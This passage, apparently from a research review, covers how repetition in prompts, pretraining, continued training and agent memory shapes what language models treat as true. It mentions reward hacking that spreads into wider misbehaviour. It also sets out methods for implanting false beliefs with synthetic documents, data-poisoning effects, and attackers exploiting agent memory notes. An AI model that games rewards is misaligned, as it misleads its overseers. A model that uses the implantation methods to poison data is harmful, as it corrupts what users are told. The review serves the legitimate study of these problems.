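The five agents were separate runs of one model, so they had more in common than the shared feed. The experiment also had no group of agents working from different material, so it can't show how much sharing the feed contributed. The judge was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have caught more.

The same thing could happen with the server. Five agents might read a log showing that a job ran on Friday and that the backup folder was empty on Saturday, and all infer that the job deletes the backups, when it moves them to an archive. The store would then hold five notes from five agents, each based on accurate information, even though none of them had observed a deletion.

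Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks whether any single post would establish the claim if that post were accurate. If a feed strongly promotes a claim and no such post exists, the monitor warns the agent, which may then answer "uncertain". With the monitor, four models' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Part of this gain may reflect greater caution. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as a correct response to a rumour, so a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66%. The models with the monitor scored 68% to 77% on feeds with fictional names and lower on feeds with real names.

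### After the prompt ends

A high rating in one context does not mean the model has consolidated the claim. Griffin and colleagues considered showing GPT-3 the statements in one prompt and testing it in another, but rejected the idea because the model had no memory between prompts. For the same reason, the extra point Gemma gives a repeated claim disappears when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software saves something. Geng and colleagues measured changes immediately after the debate or reading and did not test how long they would last.

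The rating can still have a lasting effect if the agent writes a note while the repeated claim is in its context. Some experiments on agents' memory have the agent write such a note after exposing it to group pressure. But the note may omit the claim, qualify it or state it more firmly than the model did in conversation, so a truth rating is a poor substitute for checking what the agent stores.

A prompt experiment also doesn't predict what the same repetitions would do in training. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 on the statements as well, which would have left a trace in its weights. They decided this would resemble learning facts at school more than the illusory truth effect. For a model that learns from billions of documents, the school comparison is more relevant. A model that is unaffected by five copies of a claim in a prompt may still learn the claim if it recurs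 throughout the training text.

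## Pretraining experiments: frequency against truth in the training data

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not the text is true. If a false claim is common in that text, a model that predicts well will often predict it.

### Why prediction reproduces frequencies

Suppose web pages disagree about whether a popular backup program deletes old archives by default. It doesn't, but 70% of the pages that discuss the question claim that it does. Suppose also that the words leading up to the answer are the same on every page, so the model has nothing else to go on. If the model gives the false answer a probability of p, its average loss is

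L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

Pretraining reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words that actually followed. Suppose a passage is followed by one continuation 70% of the time and by another 30% of the time, and the model gives the first a probability of p. The average loss is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7.

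| Probability given to the false answer | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

A model that almost always predicted the true answer would have about five times the loss of one that matched the frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes this kind of match between a model's probabilities and its training text, called calibration, as a natural consequence of the cross-entropy objective. Models are often calibrated after pretraining, but later training can make them less so.

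The answer a user sees also depends on how the software picks words. If it samples from the model's probabilities, the user gets the false answer 70% of the time. If it always takes the most probable answer, the user gets the false one every time, and would even if the false answer had only a 51% majority in the training text.

Real pages differ in style as well as in their answers. Suppose one page in five is careful technical documentation, and 90% of the documentation gives the right answer, compared with 15% of the other pages. The overall share of right answers is still 30%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. But a model that recognises documentation by its style can predict the right answer with probability 0.90 on those pages and 0.15 elsewhere, which lowers its average loss from 0.61 to 0.40. The same weights then produce different answers to the same question, depending on the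 text before it. Training rewards the model for recognising reliable pages, but also for reproducing the errors of unreliable ones.

### How often a fact appears

In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe web text as following a steep power law, in which a few facts recur constantly and most appear only occasionally.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and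 more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents made the difference. People who could read the background text did best on questions with few relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

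The counts are a rough measure of how often the text states a fact. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The counts also don't show how many documents copied from others. The counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five training corpora from different groups, so adding another corpus mostly adds text about facts that are already well covered.

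*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from anything else it has read. Under certain conditions, a calibrated model must make false statements about such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors. The argument does not extend to facts that occur more than once. Repetition helps here, and copies would help as much as independent reports, because the data is assumed to be true.

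Newer work with better counts also finds that frequency matters, but with exceptions. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled the people, places and other entities mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on it. The number of passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer predicted a model's accuracy better than the popularity of either one. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages but hardly better on rarer ones. But the billion-parameter model learned some facts it had seen fewer than ten times and forgot some it had seen more than a thousand times.

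The researchers also tested how easily a prompt could override what the models had learned. They gave a model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model was less likely to repeat the false answer if the subject and the original answer had often appeared together in training. Repetition in pretraining can therefore make a claim harder to override with a prompt. This is useful when the claim is true, but it would presumably also make a well-learned falsehood harder to correct.

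In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open models, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, either word for word or paraphrased.

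Each appearance quickly made the model more likely to complete sentences about the subject correctly, and then the gain faded. The first appearance had the largest effect, as it did in Hassan and Barber's experiment on people. If R is the share of the total gain that remains, the change in R between times t₁ and t₂ after the last appearance was roughly

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

where a larger a means faster forgetting. The model therefore loses about as much between steps 100 and 200 as it does between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

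Chang and colleagues infer that gains in a fact's probability build up only if the fact recurs before the previous gain vanishes. If a gain took 10,000 steps to vanish, a claim that came up every 1,000 steps would grow steadily more probable, while one that came up every 20,000 steps would start from scratch each time, however long training lasted. They call the longest interval that still allows gains to build up the learnability threshold. They estimate it by extending the forgetting curves and expect the real value to differ from fact to fact. It resembles a recurrence threshold in that rare claims don't last, but nobody sets it, and it applies to true and false claims alike.

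### Common misconceptions

These studies tested whether models recall correct or invented information. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked at cases where the common answer is wrong. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability given the training text, and distinguish it from a mistake a model makes because it has learned too little, such as a wrong product in a long multiplication.

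TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave the uninformative answer "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model truthfully answered 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest model in a family was generally the least truthful, which is what one would expect if larger models had learned the training text, including its superstitions, more thoroughly.

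Lin and colleagues wrote the benchmark's questions to expose models' tendency to repeat falsehoods, so the results do not estimate how often models do so in general. 437 of the questions were left after filtering out ones that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which could have made that model look worse. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The 58% came from a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, which fits the idea that context shifts a model's probabilities.

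Current models do much better. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that they approach the human score on a 2025 version of the test, in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. However, the wording alone can show whether some answers are true. A simple classifier that never saw the questions separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, using six features such as length, hedging and number of negations. Negations helped most, since the right response to a myth is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues released a smaller set of 476 pairs in which these features reveal very little about which answer is true.

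The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. Today's chatbots get further training after pretraining, which can teach them to reject a misconception that is still common in the pretraining text. Their high scores therefore don't show that next-word prediction has stopped favouring common falsehoods.

### When true and false answers are equally common

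A misconception and its correction usually differ in frequency, style and subject, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by using mathematics problems. In the main experiment, every problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then varied how the errors were related.

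In one example, the model has to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random condition, the wrong solution contains an unrelated slip, which might give 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, every wrong solution to this type of problem in the training text follows the same false rule. If that rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer is 2x + 5.

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and splits the other 50% evenly among ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets only 5%, so the model would get a perfect pairwise score, even though it has merely matched the frequencies in its training text and gives the wrong answers as much total probability as the correct one.

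Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are. The results for the four smaller models were:

| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise score | Random errors, share for correct answer | Coherent errors, share for correct answer |
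|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's advantage over random errors was 9 percentage points above an even split, which the pairwise score overstates as 37. Against a coherent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. The figures for coherent rules are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the figures were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

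Small models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in their training text, so the very low shares in the smallest models don't mean that these models favoured errors. In a related test with no wrong answers in the training text, the smallest model gave the correct answer a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

The pattern held in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on problems they had not seen in training. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a coherent rule. Krestnikov also tried errors that looked varied but were predictable. Each wrong answer in the training text used one of ten offsets, determined by the last digit of one number in the problem. The correct answer's share then fell to about 44%. This doesn't prove that the models had moved toward the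 false system. They may just have been less sure of the right answer, and they still gave it more probability than the specific wrong answer that followed from the rule.

The first version of the paper claimed that compression explains these results, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim and now treats compression as a motivation for the study, not something it measured. The explanation was that a correct rule summarises many answers at once, and a false rule is just as compact, whereas random errors have to be memorised one by one. The first version supported it with an experiment in which the wrong answers followed between one and ten competing rules. The pairwise score rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, which seemed to fit the explanation. But the correct answer's share was about 48% with one rule or two, and fell to 39% with ten. The pairwise score had risen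 only because the extra rules split the wrong answers into more pieces.

Frequency made a large difference when errors were coherent. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, the figure was 90%. The pairwise score is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Scattered errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct answer a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. Reber and Unkelbach's point that errors tend to vary while the truth stays the same therefore applies to models too, as long as the errors do vary.

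Scattering also affects what a model writes. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve problems by always choosing the most probable next character, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% correctly, and those trained with errors that followed a coherent rule solved 35.5%. This may be partly because no single random error was probable enough to be chosen.

A popular myth is more like the coherent condition, since people repeat roughly the same false answer. Deliberately planted documents can be consistent in the same way. But one result suggests that systematic errors don't all have the same effect. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

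It is also hard to generalize from these experiments to commercial models. The models tested are much smaller, and mathematics has rules that determine the right answer, while no rule would let a model work out a backup program's default setting. Calculating the share also requires a complete list of possible errors, which is rarely available for ordinary text. In a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, such as changing every "France" to "Japan", and the models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in slightly under half of the pairs. The models failed to favor truth over consistent falsehood in this test too, though models that see accurate text about France in billions of other documents would have more to compare the altered paragraph with.

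### Clues in the surrounding text

If neither frequency nor consistency separates true claims from false ones, their sources might. In the backup example, the model benefits from recognising careful documentation. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models do this on a larger scale. According to their persona hypothesis, sources that tend to be truthful share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model learns to group these sources together. It then infers from the context which group a text comes from and continues the text accordingly.

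They tested this with invented arithmetic in which each operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol might truly mean addition, while some simulated authors used it for subtraction. In one version of the training text, some authors were truthful about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. The model also read equations from another author who was truthful about three operations, but none in which that author used the fourth. It predicted that this author would be truthful about the fourth as well.

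In the other version, each main author was truthful about a different pair of operations, so there was no generally truthful group. The model now predicted false answers for the same reliable author, because the most similar main author was wrong about the fourth operation. Both versions contained correct answers for every operation, but the second lacked a pattern connecting them.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. Joshi and colleagues trained a chatbot, Alpaca, on true answers to most of Lin and colleagues' questions. Its share of truthful answers to the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, rose from 32% to 58% in human ratings. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, it rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Part of the larger gain may come from Alpaca learning to answer "no", which is often correct on the first set. *Taken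 out of context* (2023), which also studied training after pretraining, found that models can learn to repeat the more reliable of two conflicting sources if enough examples show which source is more reliable.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, developed the idea into a theory that doesn't depend on style. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A model that detects a false statement in a document can therefore better predict the next statement.

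They calculated how much this helps in a simple case. Each training text makes two statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both are correct. Otherwise, both answers are random. If many wrong answers are possible, a model that knows which kind of text it is reading can reduce its loss on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

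Knowing whether a text is true provides 1 bit of information when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with 99% true texts, small models eventually learned to distinguish true texts from false ones. They memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500, their internal activity began to differ between true and false texts in a way a simple classifier could detect, and they became less confident of the memorised answer after a false statement.

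A larger model, Llama-3-8B, behaved as the hypothesis predicts. When asked about someone's language, its probability of giving the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. That probability rose again when the researchers shifted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with truth. This shows that false context can mislead the model, but not that it learned this behavior because falsehoods clustered in its training text.

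Their evidence that falsehoods cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labeled how factual each event was. About 2.1% of events were labeled "certainly false". In pairs of events from the same article, both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But such labels generally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as containing a false event. The figures show that denied events cluster in news articles, which is only indirect evidence about false claims on the web.

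The theory is also limited because its simplified training text defines the "true" answer as the one that appears most often for its subject. If most pages on a subject, careful ones included, repeat the same mistake, a model that has learned to track truth in this sense will classify the mistake as true and the correction as false. Clustering can help a model discount a false claim that appears mainly alongside other false claims, such as a conspiracy theory, but it helps much less with an error that also appears in reference works.

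### What deduplication removes

Developers can also change the frequencies before training starts. They commonly deduplicate pretraining text because models trained on the result tend to perform better, though the usual aim isn't to make them more truthful. An experiment by Chang and colleagues offers a partial explanation for this improvement. Word-for-word repetition gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot what it had learned faster. Exact copies also widened the gap between reciting a sentence and recognising the same fact in other words. The difference in forgetting was small, however, and for reworded sentences it disappeared in the model trained longest.

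Deduplication removes few paraphrases. By the end of the experiment, the model had learned about as much from ten paraphrased passages as from ten identical ones. Suppose 400 websites took the false claim about the backup program from one blog post, and 30 people each tested the program and wrote up the correct answer independently. A model that matched frequencies would give the false answer the probability in the last column.

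| Training text | Pages with the false claim | Pages with the correct claim | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 sites copy the post word for word | 400 | 30 | 93% |
| The same pages after deduplication | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| 300 sites reword the post, then deduplication | 301 | 30 | 91% |

Removing exact copies corrects the first case almost perfectly but hardly affects the last, in which 300 sites made small changes to the wording. Software that rewrites articles makes such variants easy to produce. Deduplication can also discard good evidence. If the 30 testers had all filled in the same standard form, their reports might be identical, and deduplication would reduce 30 independent observations to one.

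A stricter filter could compare pages by meaning and merge those that contain the same claim. It would merge the 300 reworded posts, but also the 30 separate tests, leaving one page on each side. To keep the tests and drop the copies, developers would need to know where each page's information came from, and web pages often don't list their sources.

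## Continued-training experiments: repeating new claims to a trained model

A model that has finished pretraining can already answer most common questions, so a new claim often has to displace an existing answer. The new text is also tiny compared with the pretraining data. Developers therefore repeat new claims on purpose. They usually train the model on the new text for several epochs (complete passes through it), and they often have another language model write paraphrases, because a model trained on only one wording of a fact may recite the sentence but fail to answer questions about it. If a company trains a model for six epochs on ten paraphrases of one note about its backups, the note affects the weights 60 times, but all 60 occurrences come from one source and provide at most one independent observation.

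Developers mix old text into the new training data to prevent forgetting, a practice known as replay. Replay is also a form of repetition, and it protects whatever the old text contained, including its mistakes.

### How few exposures leave a mark

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 short texts, one at a time, into the training of three families of models. The texts ranged from plain facts to scrambled words, and each was built around one of 12 keywords. One text claimed that hurricanes are popular gathering places and that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. It took one of the eight places in each training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. Afterwards, the model also suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water.

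The researchers call this priming. They measured it by how much more probable the keyword became in unrelated sentences on the same theme:

priming score = average of [P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training]

The researchers could predict the score before training from the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little above that. Surprising text therefore had more effect, as it does by design in Titans, but here the effect spread to unrelated subjects.

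Three presentations were enough to produce this pattern, even when they were spaced 20 batches apart. But the score is a ratio, so a word whose probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 scores 100, even though the model will still hardly ever write it. The experiment shows that three presentations can measurably change a model's predictions, but not that they are enough to make it assert a claim.

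Sun and colleagues also found two ways to limit the spread. Rewriting a text so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually cut priming by a median of 75% in one family of models and 50% in the other two. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut it by a median of 96% in the first family. Both methods left the model's memory of the text itself intact, so they would limit how far a false claim spreads but wouldn't stop the model from learning it.

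### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the effect of much heavier repetition. They had a language model describe a world in which a false claim was true, then write news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 false claims, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

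They then tested whether the model used the claim, defended it and represented it internally as true. They tested use of the cake claim by asking the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the model defended the claim, they told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. For the internal test, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

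The model applied most of the claims in its work, and its answers agreed with them in four languages besides English, the language of the documents. How well a claim held up depended on how plausible it was. The last column below shows results from a stricter probe, which the researchers designed to detect implanted falsehoods and tested on a smaller model.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Survived challenges | Strict probe detected it |
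|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Never |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | 2 of 5 claims |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Yes |

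A probe can pick up on some quirk of the synthetic documents, so detecting an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. An implanted belief can also be uneven. In the case of the gravity claim, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, the researchers could use far fewer documents and repeat them over more epochs without weakening the belief. For one claim that contradicted basic knowledge, replacing 40,000 documents with 2,000 that the model saw 20 times each lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%. The model's probability of giving the false answer before training predicted much of the variation between claims, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. Claims like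 the one about Friday's backups are therefore a concern, because they are plausible and a model has probably never read anything about that server that would contradict them.

Belief in the claim was about as strong when the documents cited well-known institutions as when they cited invented ones or none. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly. The kind of source did make a difference, however, in Schuster and colleagues' prompts.

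Even a belief that passes these tests may not influence everything a developer would like it to. Some models learn to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, which researchers call reward hacking, and this can lead to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on about 56,000 documents describing a world in which people had come to see reward hacking as helpful did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

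### Repeated sentences and varied documents

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, paraphrases were less likely than exact copies to teach mere recitation, but Slocum and colleagues found a limit to paraphrasing. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. When every document paraphrased the same description of the false world, training worked about as well as with varied documents if the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well if the model had to work out the claim's consequences. Showing a fact in many different situations, not only in different words, seems to help make it usable.

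Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied a narrower kind of repetition. They trained eight models on 1,000 short false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and then tested them with a guessing game. The board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of the cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so only the model's answers can change the result. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the same way on true statements. The table shows four of the eight models.

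| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in game, true training | False capital picked in game, false training | Game accuracy, true training | Game accuracy, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
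| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

These models nearly always preferred the false capital when asked directly but rarely acted on it. The game's rule allows one wrong answer to be corrected, which explains part of the difference. But even on single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true claims.

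The two studies only loosely support the idea that short statements teach an answer while varied documents teach a belief, since false capitals also contradict basic knowledge and Tian and Rizoiu used smaller models. Their results do show that a direct question is a poor test of what training changed, whether the model gives the true answer or the false one. After 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct pick to the false capital.

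### Documents that deny the claim

Labelling a document as false may not stop a model from learning its claims. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, explaining that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Neither warning reduced belief much, except in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. When asked, the models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but either they didn't use this ability during training or they learned the claims anyway. Such labels seem to work better on people, since they lowered people's truth ratings in Ye and colleagues' analysis.

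The researchers did prevent the belief with a different approach, training a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. The belief was gone when they removed the instruction. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it says in its own voice. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the belief but did not always prevent it.

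All these warned documents went on to assert the claim at length. A fact-check, which argues against a claim throughout, might have a different effect. Tian and Rizoiu provide some evidence on corrections from a real case. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action and 24 had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on the false posts, corrected versions of them or unrelated text, with 100 passages making up less than 2% of the training text. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires.

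After training on the false posts, the model claimed in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson. It made the claim in 3 of 36 answers after training on the corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on the unrelated text. Replacing a false statement with a true one may therefore be safer than leaving it in place under a warning, though these are small numbers from three training runs per condition.

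Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183. Others mentioned 133, 18 or 13 arrests. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, passages that combined the correct figure of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson" still produced the arrest claim in 58% of answers. Passages that described charges instead never produced it, even with the inflated figure. A filter that looked only for the wrong number would miss the arrest claim, which was more persistent than the number.

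The bushfire posts are unusual in this literature because people wrote them for their own reasons. In most studies, the researchers choose a claim, write the text and train on little else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves traces in a model's activations, and its test cases include five implanted falsehoods of the same kind. Slocum and colleagues found that their models tended to bring up an implanted subject where it didn't belong, although mixing in ordinary text reduced this. A routine update trains on many subjects, so a count such as 2,000 documents may not apply to it.

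### Old facts and new ones

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportion of false statements about facts the models had already learned, such as which animal runs fastest. They trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 52 facts, each stated in many styles and formats.

| False share of the training statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
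| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The proportion of false statements seems to matter more than the count. The full dataset has about 700 statements per fact. If 10% were false and spread evenly across the facts, each fact would have about 70 false statements and 630 true ones. A recurrence threshold of five would accept all of these falsehoods, but few of them changed the model's answer. A model's preference typically stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped quickly.

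Appearing often in pretraining protected facts against misleading prompts in Gottesman and colleagues' study, but it seems to protect them less during further training. Churina and colleagues saw larger shifts on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) similarly reports that when developers update one fact, connected facts are more likely to become wrong if they are popular, and that updating a popular fact damages more other facts. Replay can reduce the damage, but its effect depends on which old facts the developers choose to repeat.

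An updated model may also accept both versions of a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models 150 invented facts, each in ten paraphrases, then changed the answer in every paraphrase and continued training. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and practically stopped giving the old one. But when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they often said yes to the old one as well as the new one. The new text had not said that the old answer was wrong. A model that learned a new backup schedule this way might correctly tell an engineer that the job runs on Saturdays, then agree with a colleague who asks whether it runs on Fridays.

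Commercial models show signs of this too. Davidson and colleagues asked versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song held a certain US chart position in a given week. The models wrongly said yes more often for songs that had held the position the week before or after than for random songs from the top ten. The controlled experiment used the same number of paraphrases for the old and new facts, so it can't show how many new statements it takes to overcome an old fact that appears more often.

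Ordinary further training doesn't necessarily remove a falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. The number of prompts on which a model gave the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the right answers to direct questions in at least 96% of cases. Yet in the guessing game, these models scored 10.8%, slightly below chance, while models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction. Corrected models scored 82.7% if the false statements had originally appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them. This suggests that it helps to keep accurate statements in the training text from the start, although the correction tests used one model and few runs.

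Adding clean data does not reliably counteract bad data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which extra clean examples strengthened the effect of a fixed set of bad ones, though they studied learned behaviours, not factual beliefs.

### Learning from its own output

A model's output can become training text for the next model. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had written, and found that rare content disappeared first. They called this model collapse. Sampling alone can cause it. Suppose a rare but correct claim appears in one document in 1,000, and the next model learns from 1,000 generated documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the claim. If so, later models can't recover it from that text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later showed that developers can prevent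 collapse by adding generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. The rare claim then stays in the training data, along with any errors in the original.

Agreement among a single model's answers to the same question can also serve as a training signal. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable if they earn a reward. Test-time reinforcement learning does this without being given the correct answers. The model attempts each question many times, and the algorithm treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

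Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a problem. Ten give the same wrong answer, six give the right one, and the other 16 give various other wrong answers. Training rewards the ten, so their shared error becomes more common in the next round and wins by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more frequent on harder questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, the probability of the model's most likely answer rises toward 1 whether or not that answer is right. In practice, chance also matters, because the reward depends on which answers the model samples. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers whose winner is settled early.

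Even so, *CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. It works because errors often scatter across different answers. In the example, the 16 scattered wrong answers rightly earn nothing, so half of the 32 rewards are correct even though the majority is wrong. The truth had the same advantage in Krestnikov's experiments with random errors, but the advantage disappears when the model tends to make one particular mistake. *TRUER* (2026) audited a training run and found that, by the end, rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the remaining reward errors.

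The 32 attempts are correlated evidence because they all come from one model. *CoRE* gives more weight to confident and coherent groups of answers, which raised the average gain from 20.4 to 21.7 points. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead uses software tools to check the attempts and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. Running code can check a calculation. To check the backup schedule, the tool would have to look at the server, because a thousand more attempts would only measure how strongly the model already leans toward an answer.

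## Memory experiments: what happens to a claim when an agent writes it down

A note in an agent's memory is usually a language model's summary of what somebody said. The summary can omit who said it, how sure they were and when it was true, and later sessions have only the note. An attacker can exploit this loss of detail, but it also happens in ordinary use.

### From remark to record

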